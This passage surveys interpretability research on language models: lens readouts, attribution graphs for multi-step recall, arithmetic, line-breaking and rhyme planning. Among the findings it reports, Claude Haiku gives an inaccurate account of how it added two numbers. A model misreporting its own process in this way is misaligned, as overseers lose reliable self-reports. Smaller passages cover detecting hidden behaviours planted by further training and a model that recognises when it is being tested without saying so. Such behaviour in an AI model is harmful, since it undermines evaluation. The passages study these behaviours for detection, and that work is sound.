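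A separate replication on two much smaller models, GPT-2 small and medium, failed. The J-lens was worse than the logit lens at recovering the model's next token at 33 of the 34 layers tested. This is weak evidence against the main claim, because the replication didn't test for unspoken intermediate concepts, and Gurnee and colleagues also found the J-lens worse at predicting the next token. But the J-lens was also worse at predicting the few tokens after that, where its focus on later words should have helped. Gurnee and colleagues studied mostly large models and left open whether smaller ones have the same structure.

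Researchers also disagree about how the layers divide. Gurnee and colleagues divide Sonnet's layers into an early band with no readable content, a middle band of intermediate concepts, and a late band devoted to the upcoming output. Hoel objects that open models show no clear division into three. Nanda saw four or five overlapping bands in Qwen, less distinct than those in Sonnet.

### One token at a time

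The lens can show only concepts that have their own token. "Prompt injection", an attack that hides instructions in text the model reads, appears as "prompt" and "injection", and someone has to notice that they belong together. Many models split numbers into single digits, so a concept such as twenty-two may have no J-lens vector. The readout also omits how concepts are related, so a list containing "spider", "legs" and "eight" doesn't show which is a property of which. Gurnee and colleagues propose ways to derive vectors for phrases, and *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) also tries to extend the readout beyond single tokens.

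What researchers discover can depend on the choice of vocabulary. Qwen has many Chinese tokens, some of which express a whole phrase. In readouts for lines of poetry, Nanda, Blank and Bhatia noticed tokens meaning "what does this mean" and "this sentence". The same tokens often appeared on puns, crossword clues and other ambiguous text, and much less often on Wikipedia articles. Steering against them made the model less likely to recognise a pun or continue a rhyme.

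This is a good candidate for an unexpected concept because nobody had set out to find a variable for working out what kind of text a sentence belongs to. The evidence is preliminary, since the researchers chose the steering prompts by hand, removing the directions had little effect, and the tokens may only indicate confusion. The lens could also miss such a concept, because an English-based vocabulary might have no single token for it.

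False positives are a more practical problem. Gurnee and colleagues found some readouts they couldn't interpret and haven't measured how common they are. When Petrowitsch and colleagues used the J-lens to look for hidden behaviours added by further training, it ranked the same unrelated tokens highly in many layers. Nanda expects many false positives and considers the lens more useful for suggesting hypotheses than for confirming them.

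The lens's reliability as a detector also depends on which words the researcher looks for. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) used the lens to predict whether a model would produce a marker connected with recognising a test. With Anthropic's readout, the median score across four benchmarks was 0.531, barely above chance (0.5). A longer word list raised the median to 0.717, although searching for chosen words makes the lens more like a probe.

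### Cleaning up the early layers

In roughly the first third of a model, J-lens readouts are mostly noise. Gurnee and colleagues could not tell whether these layers lack concepts the model could put into words, or whether the lens fails to read them. *R-lens making J-lens more faithful on early layers* (2026) gives evidence that the lens misses at least some concepts that are present. The R-lens changes only the backward pass, using rules much like RelP's to stop errors from building up across layers. For a question about the capital of the country where sushi originated, the R-lens showed "Japan" at layer 2, while the J-lens didn't show it until layer 14. At the word "Verona", the R-lens ranked "Italy" first around layer 5, while the J-lens never ranked it in the top thousand.

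The R-lens gave no advantage over the J-lens on the smallest models tested, but did better on every larger one, with the biggest gain on the 284-billion-parameter DeepSeek-V4-Flash. On nearly all models, removing R-lens directions for intermediate concepts also reduced accuracy more than removing J-lens directions, so the directions behind the R-lens's earlier readouts do affect the models' answers. Some of these readouts just repeat the current word or show a related one, such as "fifth" after "fourth", rather than a step in the reasoning. Most concepts eventually appear in the J-lens too, so the R-lens is more useful for finding when a concept first appears than for finding new ones.

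Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *The J++ Lens*, combine this backward pass with a more selective average. Some positions in a text give very noisy gradients, and the ordinary J-lens counts them as much as any other. The J++ lens sorts each layer's activations into clusters, computes a separate average Jacobian $J_{\ell,i}$ for each, and combines them:

$$J_\ell^{++} = \sum_i w_{\ell,i}\, J_{\ell,i}$$

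The weights $w_{\ell,i}$ serve mainly to discard clusters with poor readouts, and a further filter removes spurious tokens. In preliminary tests, the resulting lens showed intermediate concepts more reliably than the J-lens or the R-lens.

The improvement requires some supervision. Petrowitsch and colleagues explain that the weights are trained on questions with known intermediate steps. For example, one question asks how many chambers the organ that pumps blood has, so the lens should show "heart". The finished lens can be applied to a new prompt without naming a concept, but its training favours the kinds of intermediate step that researchers already know how to write questions about.

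## Which hidden steps has tracing found in recall, arithmetic and line-breaking?

Questions with an obvious middle step are a good first test of tracing, because researchers already know what it should find. In the best-known example, Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the words "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and the model continued with "Austin". It could have placed Dallas in Texas and then recalled the capital of Texas, or it could have memorised the answer from a similar sentence in its training data.

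### Dallas, Texas and Austin

The attribution graph, which traces effects back from the answer through the active features, contains both a longer path through "Texas" and a shortcut. In the longer path, features for "Dallas" activate features for "Texas", while features for "capital" activate a group that promotes the names of capitals in general, which the researchers labelled "say a capital". The "Texas" and "say a capital" groups together raise the logit for "Austin", partly through a third group labelled "say Austin". The shortcut is an edge from "Dallas" to "say Austin" that bypasses "Texas".

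A graph describes the replacement model, so the researchers tested it by inhibiting each group of features in Haiku itself, setting them to a negative multiple of their original activations. Inhibiting "Dallas" weakened "Texas" and "say Austin" but hardly affected "say a capital", and the model named other state capitals. Inhibiting "capital" weakened "say a capital" and "say Austin" but hardly affected "Texas". When they inhibited "say a capital", the model continued with something that wasn't a capital.

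To replace the middle step, the researchers traced the same sentence with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas" and found a matching group of features for California. Back on the Dallas prompt, they inhibited the Texas features and activated the California ones, and the model answered "Sacramento". Similar swaps worked with places that aren't US states, although the researchers had to activate those features more strongly.

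The changed answers are better evidence than the changes inside the model. The intervention holds the edited layers at fixed values up to a chosen layer, which guarantees that effects on features before that layer match the graph but doesn't guarantee that the final answer will. The swap left the Dallas features in place and the answers still changed, so the route through Texas can override the shortcut. But the researchers chose how strongly to activate California, so the experiment doesn't show how much each route normally contributes.

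This is the least surprising kind of discovery, because the researchers expected the step through Texas and earlier studies had found that models sometimes take such steps. Lindsey and colleagues also warn that their published cases are successes. They got satisfying insight from graphs for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

### What was known about two-step recall

Two-step recall was already a well-developed hypothesis. Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues tested it in *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?* (2024), giving three sizes of Meta's LLaMA-2 45,595 prompts such as "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is". In this example, the unstated middle step, or *bridge entity*, is Stevie Wonder.

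For the first step, they checked whether mentioning "Superstition" instead of another song, such as "Thriller", made the model's activations point more strongly to Stevie Wonder's name. They measured this with the logit lens at the end of the phrase describing the singer. The signal for the name increased about 70% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. For the second step, they strengthened that signal inside the model and checked whether its predictions moved closer to those for "The mother of Stevie Wonder is". They did 60% of the time. Both steps succeeded in about 40% of cases, compared with 25% by chance.

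Results varied widely around these averages, depending on the type of question. For up to 23% of the 52 question types, strong evidence for both steps appeared in more than 80% of cases. Larger models did better at the first step but not at the second. Yang and colleagues looked for any sign of the two-step route, even where it wasn't the main cause of the answer. They also had to name the bridge entity in advance, which a trace doesn't require.

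Correct answers are weak evidence of two-step recall because a model may have learned a shortcut, like the one from Dallas to Austin. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) avoided such shortcuts by training models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on invented facts that no training text could have linked. The models failed to combine two invented facts without writing out the steps, but could succeed when one fact was invented and the other real. So models can do two-step recall without a shortcut in at least some cases, though it depends on how they learned the facts.

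More recent models do better. *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, a post on the forum LessWrong, attributes much of the earlier success to memorisation and shortcuts. It tests models on new questions, such as which element's atomic number equals Tesla's age at death (86, so radon). When answering immediately, Google's Gemini 3 Pro got 60% of two-step questions and 34% of three-step questions right, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 got 31% and 7%.

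Finding the bridge entity inside a model doesn't show that the model uses it. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) summarises earlier studies in which models retrieved the correct bridge but later layers often failed to use it. In *Latent Concept Disentanglement in Transformer-based Language Models* (2025), Google's Gemma-2-27B received lists that paired a place with the capital of its country, such as Lausanne with Bern, without naming the country, which is the bridge. The model inferred the country internally, through a very small set of attention heads.

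The steps may not follow one another in order through the layers, either. *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) proposes that models recall facts both from layer to layer and from token to token, as the context builds up. The context can therefore bring up knowledge for a later step before the earlier step is complete. It is unclear how much this affects the answer, but the effect seems larger in weaker models and on questions with more steps. A graph drawn as a single chain could easily hide this overlap.

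### Swapping the middle step in many questions

The Dallas swap covers one question, but *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, the study that introduced the J-lens, repeated the idea on 50 two-step factual questions. For each question, the researchers swapped the J-lens vector of the unspoken concept with that of a random alternative from the same category, then checked whether the model's top answer changed to match the alternative. It did in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. These results show that the models use these concepts, but they don't show that the method discovered them, because the researchers knew all 50 middle steps beforehand.

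As with France and Paris, overlap between vectors could make such a swap succeed for the wrong reason. If the vector for "spider" includes a little of "8" and the vector for "ant" includes a little of "6", swapping them could change the answer even if the model never used the animal. But in that case, the swap should work at the same depth in the network as directly exchanging 8 for 6.

To check this, the researchers applied both swaps to different ranges of layers in Sonnet 4.5. Swapping the middle concept took effect a median of about 17% earlier than swapping the answer. A hidden answer is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation, although the comparison covers only successful swaps and the vectors may still overlap somewhat.

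A further test, on 90 questions, found each concept without the lens. The researchers averaged the model's activations over prompts that implied the same concept in different ways and asked different things about it, then subtracted the average over all concepts. A few J-lens vectors could account for only 10% to 15% of the variance of the resulting vectors. Swapping only the part they accounted for changed the answer as intended in 61% of trials, while swapping the much larger remainder did so in 28%. That 28% fell to 6% when the researchers held the lens part at its original value. Most of the remainder's effect therefore seems to come from later layers turning it back into the form that the lens detects.

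In all 50 original questions, the middle concept is a single token. In a separate set of questions, swapping J-lens vectors worked much less well when the concept took several tokens. For these longer concepts, the researchers built a vector for each word from passages that lead up to it. Swapping the "Tchaikovsky" vector for the "Beethoven" one changed the model's answer about the nationality of the composer of *Swan Lake* from "Russian" to "German". The 70% figure therefore applies to single-token concepts, which suit the J-lens, and the lower success rate on longer names reflects a limit of the lens more than of the model.

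Whether a swap works also depends on the type of concept. The researchers tested whether the same vector worked for several questions, for example whether replacing France with China changed the capital, the language and the continent. Swaps between countries gave the right new answer in 42 of 48 trials, but swaps between number words did so in none of 48. Either the model handles small numbers in a form that the lens doesn't capture, or the vectors for number words are the wrong ones.

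### Three numbers in the right order

The lens can nevertheless show numbers that a model works out partway through a calculation. The same study gave Opus 4.5 the calculation (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, which it correctly answered with 49. The researchers expected to see the intermediate results 21 and 42. With the network's layers scaled from 0 to 100, 21 reached the top of the lens readout at around layer 71 and 42 about eight layers later. The answer, 49, reached the top only in the last few layers.

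To test whether the order was real, the researchers replaced each number at one layer at a time. They took the average activation over prompts in which the middle result was some other number, subtracted the average for the true number, and added the difference to the residual stream. Replacing 21 changed the answer at around layer 71, but not at much earlier or later layers. Replacing 42 worked at around layer 79, and replacing 49 worked only near the last layer. Each number therefore affects the answer at about the depth where the lens first shows it clearly.

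An attribution graph computed on Sonnet 4.5, with J-lens vectors as nodes, showed a step that a person writing out the calculation would probably leave out. The node for 42 had 21 as an input, but it also had one labelled "doubled", as if the model had merged "multiply" and "2" into one operation. The edge from "doubled" was fairly weak, but replacing "doubled" with "tripled" changed the answer to 70, which is 21 × 3 + 7. The example is modest because doubling is a familiar idea. The intermediate variable was still unexpected, since the prompt contains only a multiplication sign and a 2, and the researchers had set out to follow the numbers.

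Other swaps showed that the model uses each result as an input to the next operation. Replacing 42 with 63 gave 70 (63 + 7), and replacing 21 with 63 gave 133 (63 × 2 + 7). The graph showed the result of the first addition, 21, but almost nothing about how the model computed it. Swapping out the lens vectors that represent 4 or 17 had essentially no effect. Most of the influence on the answer ran through nodes that collect whatever the lens vectors don't capture.

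### Adding 36 and 59

Graphs built from transcoder features give a closer look at how a model adds. Lindsey and colleagues traced Claude 3.5 Haiku's answer to 36 + 59 and found that the model doesn't work from right to left and carry, as children learn to do at school. It runs two main calculations side by side:

| Path | What the features respond to | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Rough size | A number near 36 plus a number near 60 | The sum is near 92 |
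| Last digit | A number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 | The sum ends in 5 |

Together they give 95, the only number within 5 of 92 that ends in 5. To see what each feature does, the researchers recorded its activation on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and plotted the results on a grid. A feature that depends on the total appears as a diagonal stripe, while one that depends on last digits appears as a regular pattern of dots.

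The feature for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" works like one entry in a memorised addition table. There is a mathematical reason for the model to need such entries. Suppose a feature receives a contribution $u(a)$ from the first number and $v(b)$ from the second, and is active when their sum exceeds a threshold $\theta$. For it to recognise every pair that adds up to 5, it must be active for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3:

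$$u(1) + v(4) > \theta, \qquad u(2) + v(3) > \theta$$

Adding these gives $u(1) + v(4) + u(2) + v(3) > 2\theta$. The same four terms also make up the inputs for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4, so at least one of those inputs must exceed $\theta$, and the feature would also be active for a sum of 4 or 6. The model can avoid this by recognising particular pairs first and combining them in a later layer.

Interventions mostly supported the two-path account. Inhibiting the features for a final 6 weakened the last-digit path but left the rough size intact, and the model answered 98, which has the right tens digit and the last digit that 9 + 9 would give. But inhibiting the features for a final 9 gave 91, not the 92 that 6 + 6 would suggest, so the first result may be partly luck.

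Researchers studying other models had already suggested that language models add by combining several rules of thumb, so the two paths were partly expected. More surprisingly, Lindsey and colleagues noticed that the table-entry feature was also active in many texts that weren't arithmetic problems. In one, a table of astronomical measurements, a measurement began at minute 6 and earlier ones had lasted 38 or 39 minutes. The feature was active exactly where the model had to predict the end time, minute 45.

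Another was a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, from 1995. The journal's first volume appeared in 1960, so each volume's year is 1959 plus its number, and the last two digits here come from 36 + 59. The researchers traced the predicted year and found five features from the plain arithmetic graphs, and others for when the journal was founded. Replacing the feature for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" with the one for "ends in 9 plus ends in 9" changed the predicted year from 1995 to 1998.

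Addition is familiar, but nobody had set out to look for it in citations. Examples of texts that activate the feature first suggested this role, and the trace and the swap then tested it. The researchers still don't know how the model recognises that a citation calls for addition, or how it identifies which numbers to add.

The same table entries can also supply an intermediate result. On (4 + 5) × 3, features for 4 + 5 push the model towards saying "9". Other features detect that the expression continues, and both sets of features lead to steps that use the 9 to reach 27.

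When the researchers asked Haiku how it had got 95, it described adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens. They traced the answer again in this conversation and found the same features. The explanation is correct about using a memorised result for 6 + 9 but wrong about the carrying. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training data, separately from learning to add.

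### Knowing when to break a line

The line-breaking study, *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025), went furthest beyond what its researchers had expected. It examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku continues text with lines of limited width, as in old emails or scanned articles. The model has to start a new line when the next word won't fit, but its input consists of tokens, which don't show how many characters they contain. It also has to infer the line width from earlier lines. On prose wrapped at widths from 15 to 150 characters, Haiku usually placed line breaks correctly by the third line.

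In the main example, lines can hold 50 characters and the current one has 42. The most likely next word is "aluminum", which needs ten characters including its space and full stop, so the model breaks the line. The researchers knew the model must somehow track the length of the line. They first looked for how it did so with probes and patching, but made little progress. They didn't think to separate the current character count from the total width, didn't expect the model to store the width only at line breaks, and started with probes that assumed each quantity lay along a straight line.

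In the attribution graph for line-breaking, features for the width of the previous line and features for the position in the current line together activate features for the space remaining. These combine with a "say aluminum" feature to activate a feature for a next word that won't fit. This last feature, the most influential in the graph, raises the logit for a line break and lowers the logit for "aluminum".

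One feature on the last word before the break was active when the line had about 35 to 55 characters, and another when it had about 45 to 65. The researchers searched for similar features and found ten, which together cover counts up to 150. The ranges overlap and get wider as the count rises, much as they do when animals' brains represent numbers and places.

These ten features are points along one continuous curve. The researchers averaged the residual stream for each count from 1 to 150 and found that six dimensions captured 95% of the variation between the averages. Within those dimensions, the count follows a twisting path, so neighbouring counts lie close together while more distant ones are easy to tell apart. Placing 150 distinguishable values on a straight line would require very large vectors, and giving each value its own dimension would take 150 dimensions instead of six. A linear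 probe predicted the count with an $R^2$ of 0.985, but as with OthelloGPT, the good probe score didn't show how the model represented the information.

### Comparing two lengths by rotation

The curve also makes it easier to compare the count with the width. On a straight line, the dot product used by attention would simply multiply the two numbers, which has no peak at any particular gap between them. A circle shows how a curve helps. Place count $i$ at angle $\alpha i$ and width $k$ at angle $\alpha k$, then rotate the count forward by $\alpha\varepsilon$. The dot product becomes

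$$\cos\big(\alpha(k - i - \varepsilon)\big)$$

This is largest when exactly $\varepsilon$ characters remain, whatever the width. The model's curves are more complicated than circles, but Gurnee and colleagues found attention heads that do something very similar. These *boundary heads* turn the curve for the count so that each count lines up with a slightly larger width. They attend to the previous line break when the current line is nearly full.

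The first such head that the researchers studied gave similar outputs with 5 and with 17 characters remaining, so one head isn't enough to tell how many remain. Other heads in the same layer use different offsets, and the sum of the heads' outputs distinguishes the whole range.

To decide whether to break the line, the model still has to compare the remaining space with the length of the next word. Late in the network, it represents these two lengths in nearly perpendicular directions, so a flat boundary can separate words that fit from words that don't. On real text, a boundary based on three dimensions ranked a random line break above a random non-break 91% of the time.

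Many attention heads together compute the character count. Heads in the first layer estimate it by multiplying the number of tokens since the last line break by an average of about four characters per token, then correcting for unusually long or short tokens. Five heads in that layer estimate the count with an $R^2$ of 0.93, and eleven heads across the first two layers reach 0.97.

### Changing the count and fooling it

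Gurnee and colleagues tested the count in two ways. Removing the subspace that held it from an early layer made the model much worse at predicting line breaks, but had little effect on other tokens. They also changed the count directly. If $\mu_{42}$ is the average activation at 42 characters and $\mu_c$ the average at some other count $c$, the edited activation is

$$a_{\text{patched}} = a - \mu_{42} + \mu_c$$

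They made this change in three neighbouring early layers, at the last two tokens before the break. Editing only the six dimensions of the curve was enough to change whether the model broke the line. A similar edit to the number of characters remaining also worked.

Another kind of test changed only the text. Some of the heads that help with counting normally attend from one line break to the previous one, but in records of code changes they also attend to the marker "@@". The researchers predicted that adding "@@" to ordinary prose would disturb the count, and it did disrupt the prediction of line breaks. They tried 180 two-character strings, and most lowered the probability of a line break only moderately. The few that lowered it much more were mostly symbols from code, and strings that drew more attention away from the line breaks tended to have a larger effect. These results support the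 account without relying on edits that might push the model into unnatural states.

A character count was expected because the task requires one, but its location, its curved form and the rotation that compares it with the line width were unexpected. Tracing backward from Haiku's line break found the count, a kind of variable that the J-lens missed in Sonnet 4.5.

The features alone didn't give a simple explanation. Gurnee and colleagues say that breaking a curve into many features imposes a "complexity tax", which they removed only by studying the geometry by hand. This was possible because a character count is much easier to check than a variable with no obvious scale. It is also unclear how widely the mechanism applies. *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* repeated the line-wrapping task on open models and found that size alone doesn't determine how well a model predicts line breaks.

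## Do language models choose a rhyme before writing the line?

When Lindsey and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote a rhyming couplet, the result contradicted their expectations. They gave the model the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," and it continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". They had thought it would improvise, with features for the rhyme and the topic jointly favouring "rabbit" at the end of the line. According to a summary by Anthropic, they had even set out to show that the model didn't plan ahead.

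### The trace from "rabbit"

The attribution graph leads from the logit for "rabbit" back to the line break before the second line. Features on "it" activate features for the rhyme sound, which activate features at the line break for two candidate words, "rabbit" and "habit". These candidate features feed into features at the end of the second line that promote saying "rabbit". Features like these are also active outside planning. For example, a "green" feature that plays the same role in another poem is active on the word "green" in ordinary text, even when it is misspelled.

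Lindsey and colleagues then suppressed Haiku's "rabbit" and "habit" features and added the "green" one, at one token position at a time. The last word changed only when they did this at the line break.

To test whether the planned word also affects the words before it, they traced "like" in the same line. The "rabbit" features appeared in that graph too, promoting features that are active before comparisons such as "like a". With the "rabbit" features suppressed, the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit", which leads up to the other candidate, "habit".

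They also added a "rabbit" or "green" feature in a random sample of 25 poems, and the line ended in the added word in 70% of cases. After "The silver moon casts its gentle light," the model wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green", which doesn't rhyme but still makes sense. In one published example, adding "rabbit" produced a line ending in "a timid hare", so the feature seems to represent the animal as well as the word.

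Features for planned words appeared in only about half of the poems investigated. Either the transcoder lacks features for some planned words, or Claude Haiku doesn't always plan. The graph can't show which, because the node for a planned word would be missing in both cases.

### Forward and backward planning

Later studies distinguish two kinds of planning that occurred together in the carrot poem. In *forward planning*, the model represents its target at an earlier position, and this representation helps produce the target. In *backward planning*, the representation also shapes the words in between so that they lead up to the target. The "rabbit" features at the line break are evidence of forward planning, and the change from "like a starving" to "a powerful" is evidence of backward planning.

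*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) counts a representation of a future word as planning only if it both causes the model to write that word later and influences the words leading up to it. A model reading "The capital of Texas" may already represent Austin at the word "Texas", and deleting that representation may stop it from saying "Austin" later. But the model would write "is" in any case, so it isn't working backward from Austin. The paper also rejects successful probing as evidence of planning. If a model only ever counts 0, 2, 4, 6, a probe could probably predict many of its future tokens, even though counting doesn't require a plan.

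A model can't rhyme a couplet without carrying some information from the first line to the second, so a rhyme alone doesn't show that it chose the word in advance. It could look back at "grab it" and use the sound only when it reaches the last word.

### Steering the rhyme in 23 open models

Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Plan?*, looked for both kinds of planning in 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, and did so without transcoders. They collected first lines for ten different rhymes, averaged the activations near the end of the line for each rhyme, and subtracted one average from another:

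$$s_{1 \to 2} = 1.5\,(\bar{x}_2 - \bar{x}_1)$$

Adding this vector at a single token, the last word of the first line, was enough to switch the rhyme. In most models, steered lines ended in the new rhyme about as often as unsteered lines ended in the correct one. The words before the rhyme changed too. Gemma 2 9B wrote "Soaring above where true joy will sing" without steering and "Soaring above bathed in a golden light" when steered towards "-ight".

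Their most useful test of backward planning needs no steering. They took a couplet whose second line a model had written, deleted the first line and the last word of the second, and had the model fill in that word again. For example, "And stood for years, enduring every trick" followed a line ending in "brick". If the model had built the second line to end in an "-ick" word, such a word should still be likely without the first line. All 23 models produced the original rhyme more often than chance, which they estimated from how often the other rhymes appeared.

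So the lines do favour their rhymes, but not necessarily because the model planned them. A first line that ends in "night" is probably about the night, and a second line on the same subject may suit "light" for that reason alone.

Two further results make these models look less like Haiku. Steering at the line break had a pronounced effect only in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B. Maar and colleagues could also steer the rhyme sound well but had less control over the particular word, whereas Haiku's candidates were particular words. When they tried to make a model prefer "light" to "night" or the reverse, they could shift the probability by at most 20% in Gemma 2 9B and 50% in Gemma 3 27B.

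### Looking back near the end of the line

Hanna and Ameisen traced couplets in five Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. In the larger models, they found a circuit that retrieves the rhyme sound partway through the second line. For example, the 14B model followed "Fury burns where calm once stayed," with "Hope flickers where the shadows laid". There was little sign of a plan at the start of that line. About halfway through, features that represent being near the end of a line of poetry became active and directed attention back to the end of the first line. This brought features for the "-ayed" sound into the second line, where they stayed active until the model wrote "laid".

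To test whether models plan rhymes ahead, Hanna and Ameisen suppressed the rhyme features at the end of the first line and amplified those from a different couplet. The larger models switched to the new rhyme about 40% of the time, which is a fair rate given that even the 14B model normally rhymes only about 60% of the time.

They then checked whether the words leading up to the new rhyme suited it. They removed the last word from both the original line and the steered one, then let the model finish each while still steering it towards the new rhyme. The model produced the new rhyme about equally often in both, so the changes to the earlier words had not made that rhyme easier to reach. This test is more demanding than checking whether earlier words change, which is all a single example like "a powerful habit" can show.

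It may also be too demanding. With steering still on, the model could get the new rhyme from the first line regardless of the second, which could hide a small contribution from the second line. Maar and colleagues deleted the first line, so the model could get the rhyme only from the second. This could explain why they found backward planning in Qwen models while Hanna and Ameisen found little.

Qwen models do plan backward over one or two words. "Someone who handles financial records is" should continue with "an accountant", and the model can't choose "an" without anticipating the noun. Qwen-3 14B chose "an" in over 80% of the cases that called for it, while the two smallest models always chose "a". Features for "accountant" were active before the article. Setting such features to zero made the correct "an" less likely, and multiplying them by five made it more likely in cases the model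 had got wrong. Freezing all the other features made both effects much weaker, so the noun's features work partly through later features rather than simply overlapping with "an".

A small minority of couplets showed something similar, such as a "say night" feature that was active before "in the night". The paper suggests that longer plans come late because pretraining gives the model little reason to learn them. In training, the model always sees the correct preceding words, which already lead up to the next word even if the model failed to prepare for it.

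### Rhymes that are present but unused

*Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) examined 14 models from three families, the largest with 70 billion parameters. Linear probes could predict the rhyme word from activations at the line break. In the largest model of each family, they did so clearly better than probes at the first token of the new line. In ordinary text, probes predicting tokens eight positions ahead did no better than guessing from word frequencies. These results are consistent with all three of the largest models planning at the line break, but they show only that the information is present, not that the models use it.

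Ma and Rui got a different result with patching. They took activations from a first line with another rhyme, such as one ending in "fear" instead of "fright", and inserted them at one token in every layer. The table shows how often the finished couplet used the other rhyme in four of the models.

| Model | Patched at the last word | Patched at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 90% | 0% |
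| Gemma 3 27B | 85% | 67% |
| Qwen3 32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 75% | 2% |

Only Gemma 3 27B used the information at the line break to produce the rhyme. In its early layers, the rhyme depends on the last word of the first line, and from around layer 30 it depends on the line break instead. Five attention heads transfer most of the information from that word to the line break. Patching only the route through these heads changed the rhyme in 57% of couplets, compared with 63% when the researchers replaced everything at the line break in the best single layer.

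These percentages come from only five pairs of prompts. The prompts also included the first few words of the second line, and Ma and Rui measured only the rhyme. They therefore located a forward plan but didn't test for a backward one.

### The smallest models

In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) gave the same carrot line to the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 2B, which wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." They found no feature that both pointed to "habit" in advance and affected the words before it. Features promoting "habit" mattered only at the last word, so this model seems to have improvised the rhyme.

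The same model did plan in some programming tasks. In one, it had to sort a list of pairs by their second element, which has index 1 in Python. When it was about to write a comma after the name of the list, features for the later "1" were already active. Suppressing them made the model close the bracket instead of writing the comma, and the program failed its test.

In *Planning or Improvisation?*, Jacopin (2026) adapted the Haiku intervention to four open models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters. Jacopin added a feature for a word such as "around" at the line break and let the model write the whole line. Gemma 2 2B opened the line with that word in 703 of 720 samples, but the rhyme at the end didn't change to match it. One typical result was "Around the beach he soon found out," which still rhymed with "about" from the prompt.

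The number of lines ending in the added word's rhyme group rose from 21 to 38 out of 720, but the increase fell from 17 to 0 when Jacopin left out every line containing the added word. Those lines don't by themselves show planning, because a line that starts with "around" may also end with it, or with "found", without any plan.

Jacopin may still have tested the wrong features, having chosen them because they directly promote a word, whereas Lindsey and colleagues found theirs by tracing back from a rhyme. To avoid relying on features, Jacopin also replaced the entire residual stream at the line break with the one from a poem with a different rhyme. In Gemma 2 2B, the only model that rhymed reliably enough for this test, the rhyme changed in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the replacement. That difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.12). Jacopin concludes that the Haiku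 result may not extend to models this small, not that it is wrong.

### From "fight" to "light"

The clearest case of a planned word outside Claude Haiku comes from a newer model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, the model followed "The soldier marched into the night," with "Prepared to face the coming fight." The J-lens already showed "fight" at the start of the second line. When the researchers swapped the lens coordinates of "fight" and "light", the ending changed from "coming fight" to "morning light", so the word before the rhyme also changed to fit the new target.

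Both words rhyme with "night", so this swap tests whether the model had chosen a particular word. Steering toward a particular word worked poorly in the open models. But this is one example, and the reported change starts only one word before the rhyme, about as far back as "an" is from "accountant". The researchers also made the swap at every token, so the result doesn't show that the line break has a special role.

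Removing the strongest lens directions made Sonnet worse at writing sonnets, but it also hurt translation and summarisation, so this is weak evidence about rhyme in particular. It is unclear whether the result extends to other models, because the poetry test failed on Qwen 3.6 27B.

### What the studies disagree about

| Study | Models | Where the rhyme is represented early | Do earlier words lead up to it? |
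|---|---|---|---|
| Lindsey and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Words at the line break, in about half of poems | Yes |
| Nainani and colleagues | Gemma 2 2B | Nowhere, in the carrot couplet | No |
| Maar and colleagues | 23 open models, 1B–32B | Sound on the last word; also at the line break in two Gemma models | Yes, more than chance |
| Hanna and Ameisen | Qwen-3, 0.6B–14B | Sound at the end of the first line | Rarely |
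| Ma and Rui | 14 open models, 0.6B–70B | Last word in most; also the line break in Gemma 3 27B | Not tested |
| *Verbalizable Representations* | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | A word at the start of the second line | Yes, in one example |
| Jacopin | Four open models, 0.6B–2.6B | Not found at the line break | Not tested |

Much of the disagreement is over what counts as a plan. Maar and colleagues describe implicit planning as universal, largely because steering at the last word works in every model they tried. Ma and Rui got the same result from patching in most models, and take it to mean that these models keep drawing information from the rhyme word as they write. The Qwen circuit fits that interpretation. The two studies agree about the line break in Gemma 3 27B and in the Qwen and Llama models.

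The choice between patching and steering doesn't explain much. Ma and Rui repeated their experiment on the largest model in each family with steering vectors like those of Maar and colleagues, and again only Gemma 3 27B responded at the line break. The method may matter more for the size of an effect. Jacopin measured a steering vector nearly 30 times as long in Gemma 2 2B as in Llama 3.2 1B, so the same multiplier of 1.5 may steer some models more strongly than others.

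Larger models rhyme better and plan more on most measures. But Gemma 2 9B responds to steering at the line break and Llama 3.1 70B doesn't, so architecture or training must matter too. Haiku may also be less unusual than it looks. The position test on Haiku used features for whole words, so it doesn't rule out a role for the rhyme sound on "it", which the graph includes.

A real disagreement remains about backward planning in couplets. The two tests hide different things from the model, and running both on the same lines would show how much of the disagreement this difference explains.

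### Do models plan when nobody steers them?

Steering may put a plan into the model that wasn't there before. Haiku could write towards "green" after someone adds a "green" feature at the line break without ever choosing a rhyme there itself. Ma and Rui raise this worry about their own result in Gemma 3 27B. It is a fair objection to the 70% figure, which shows only what Haiku can do with a plan it has been given.

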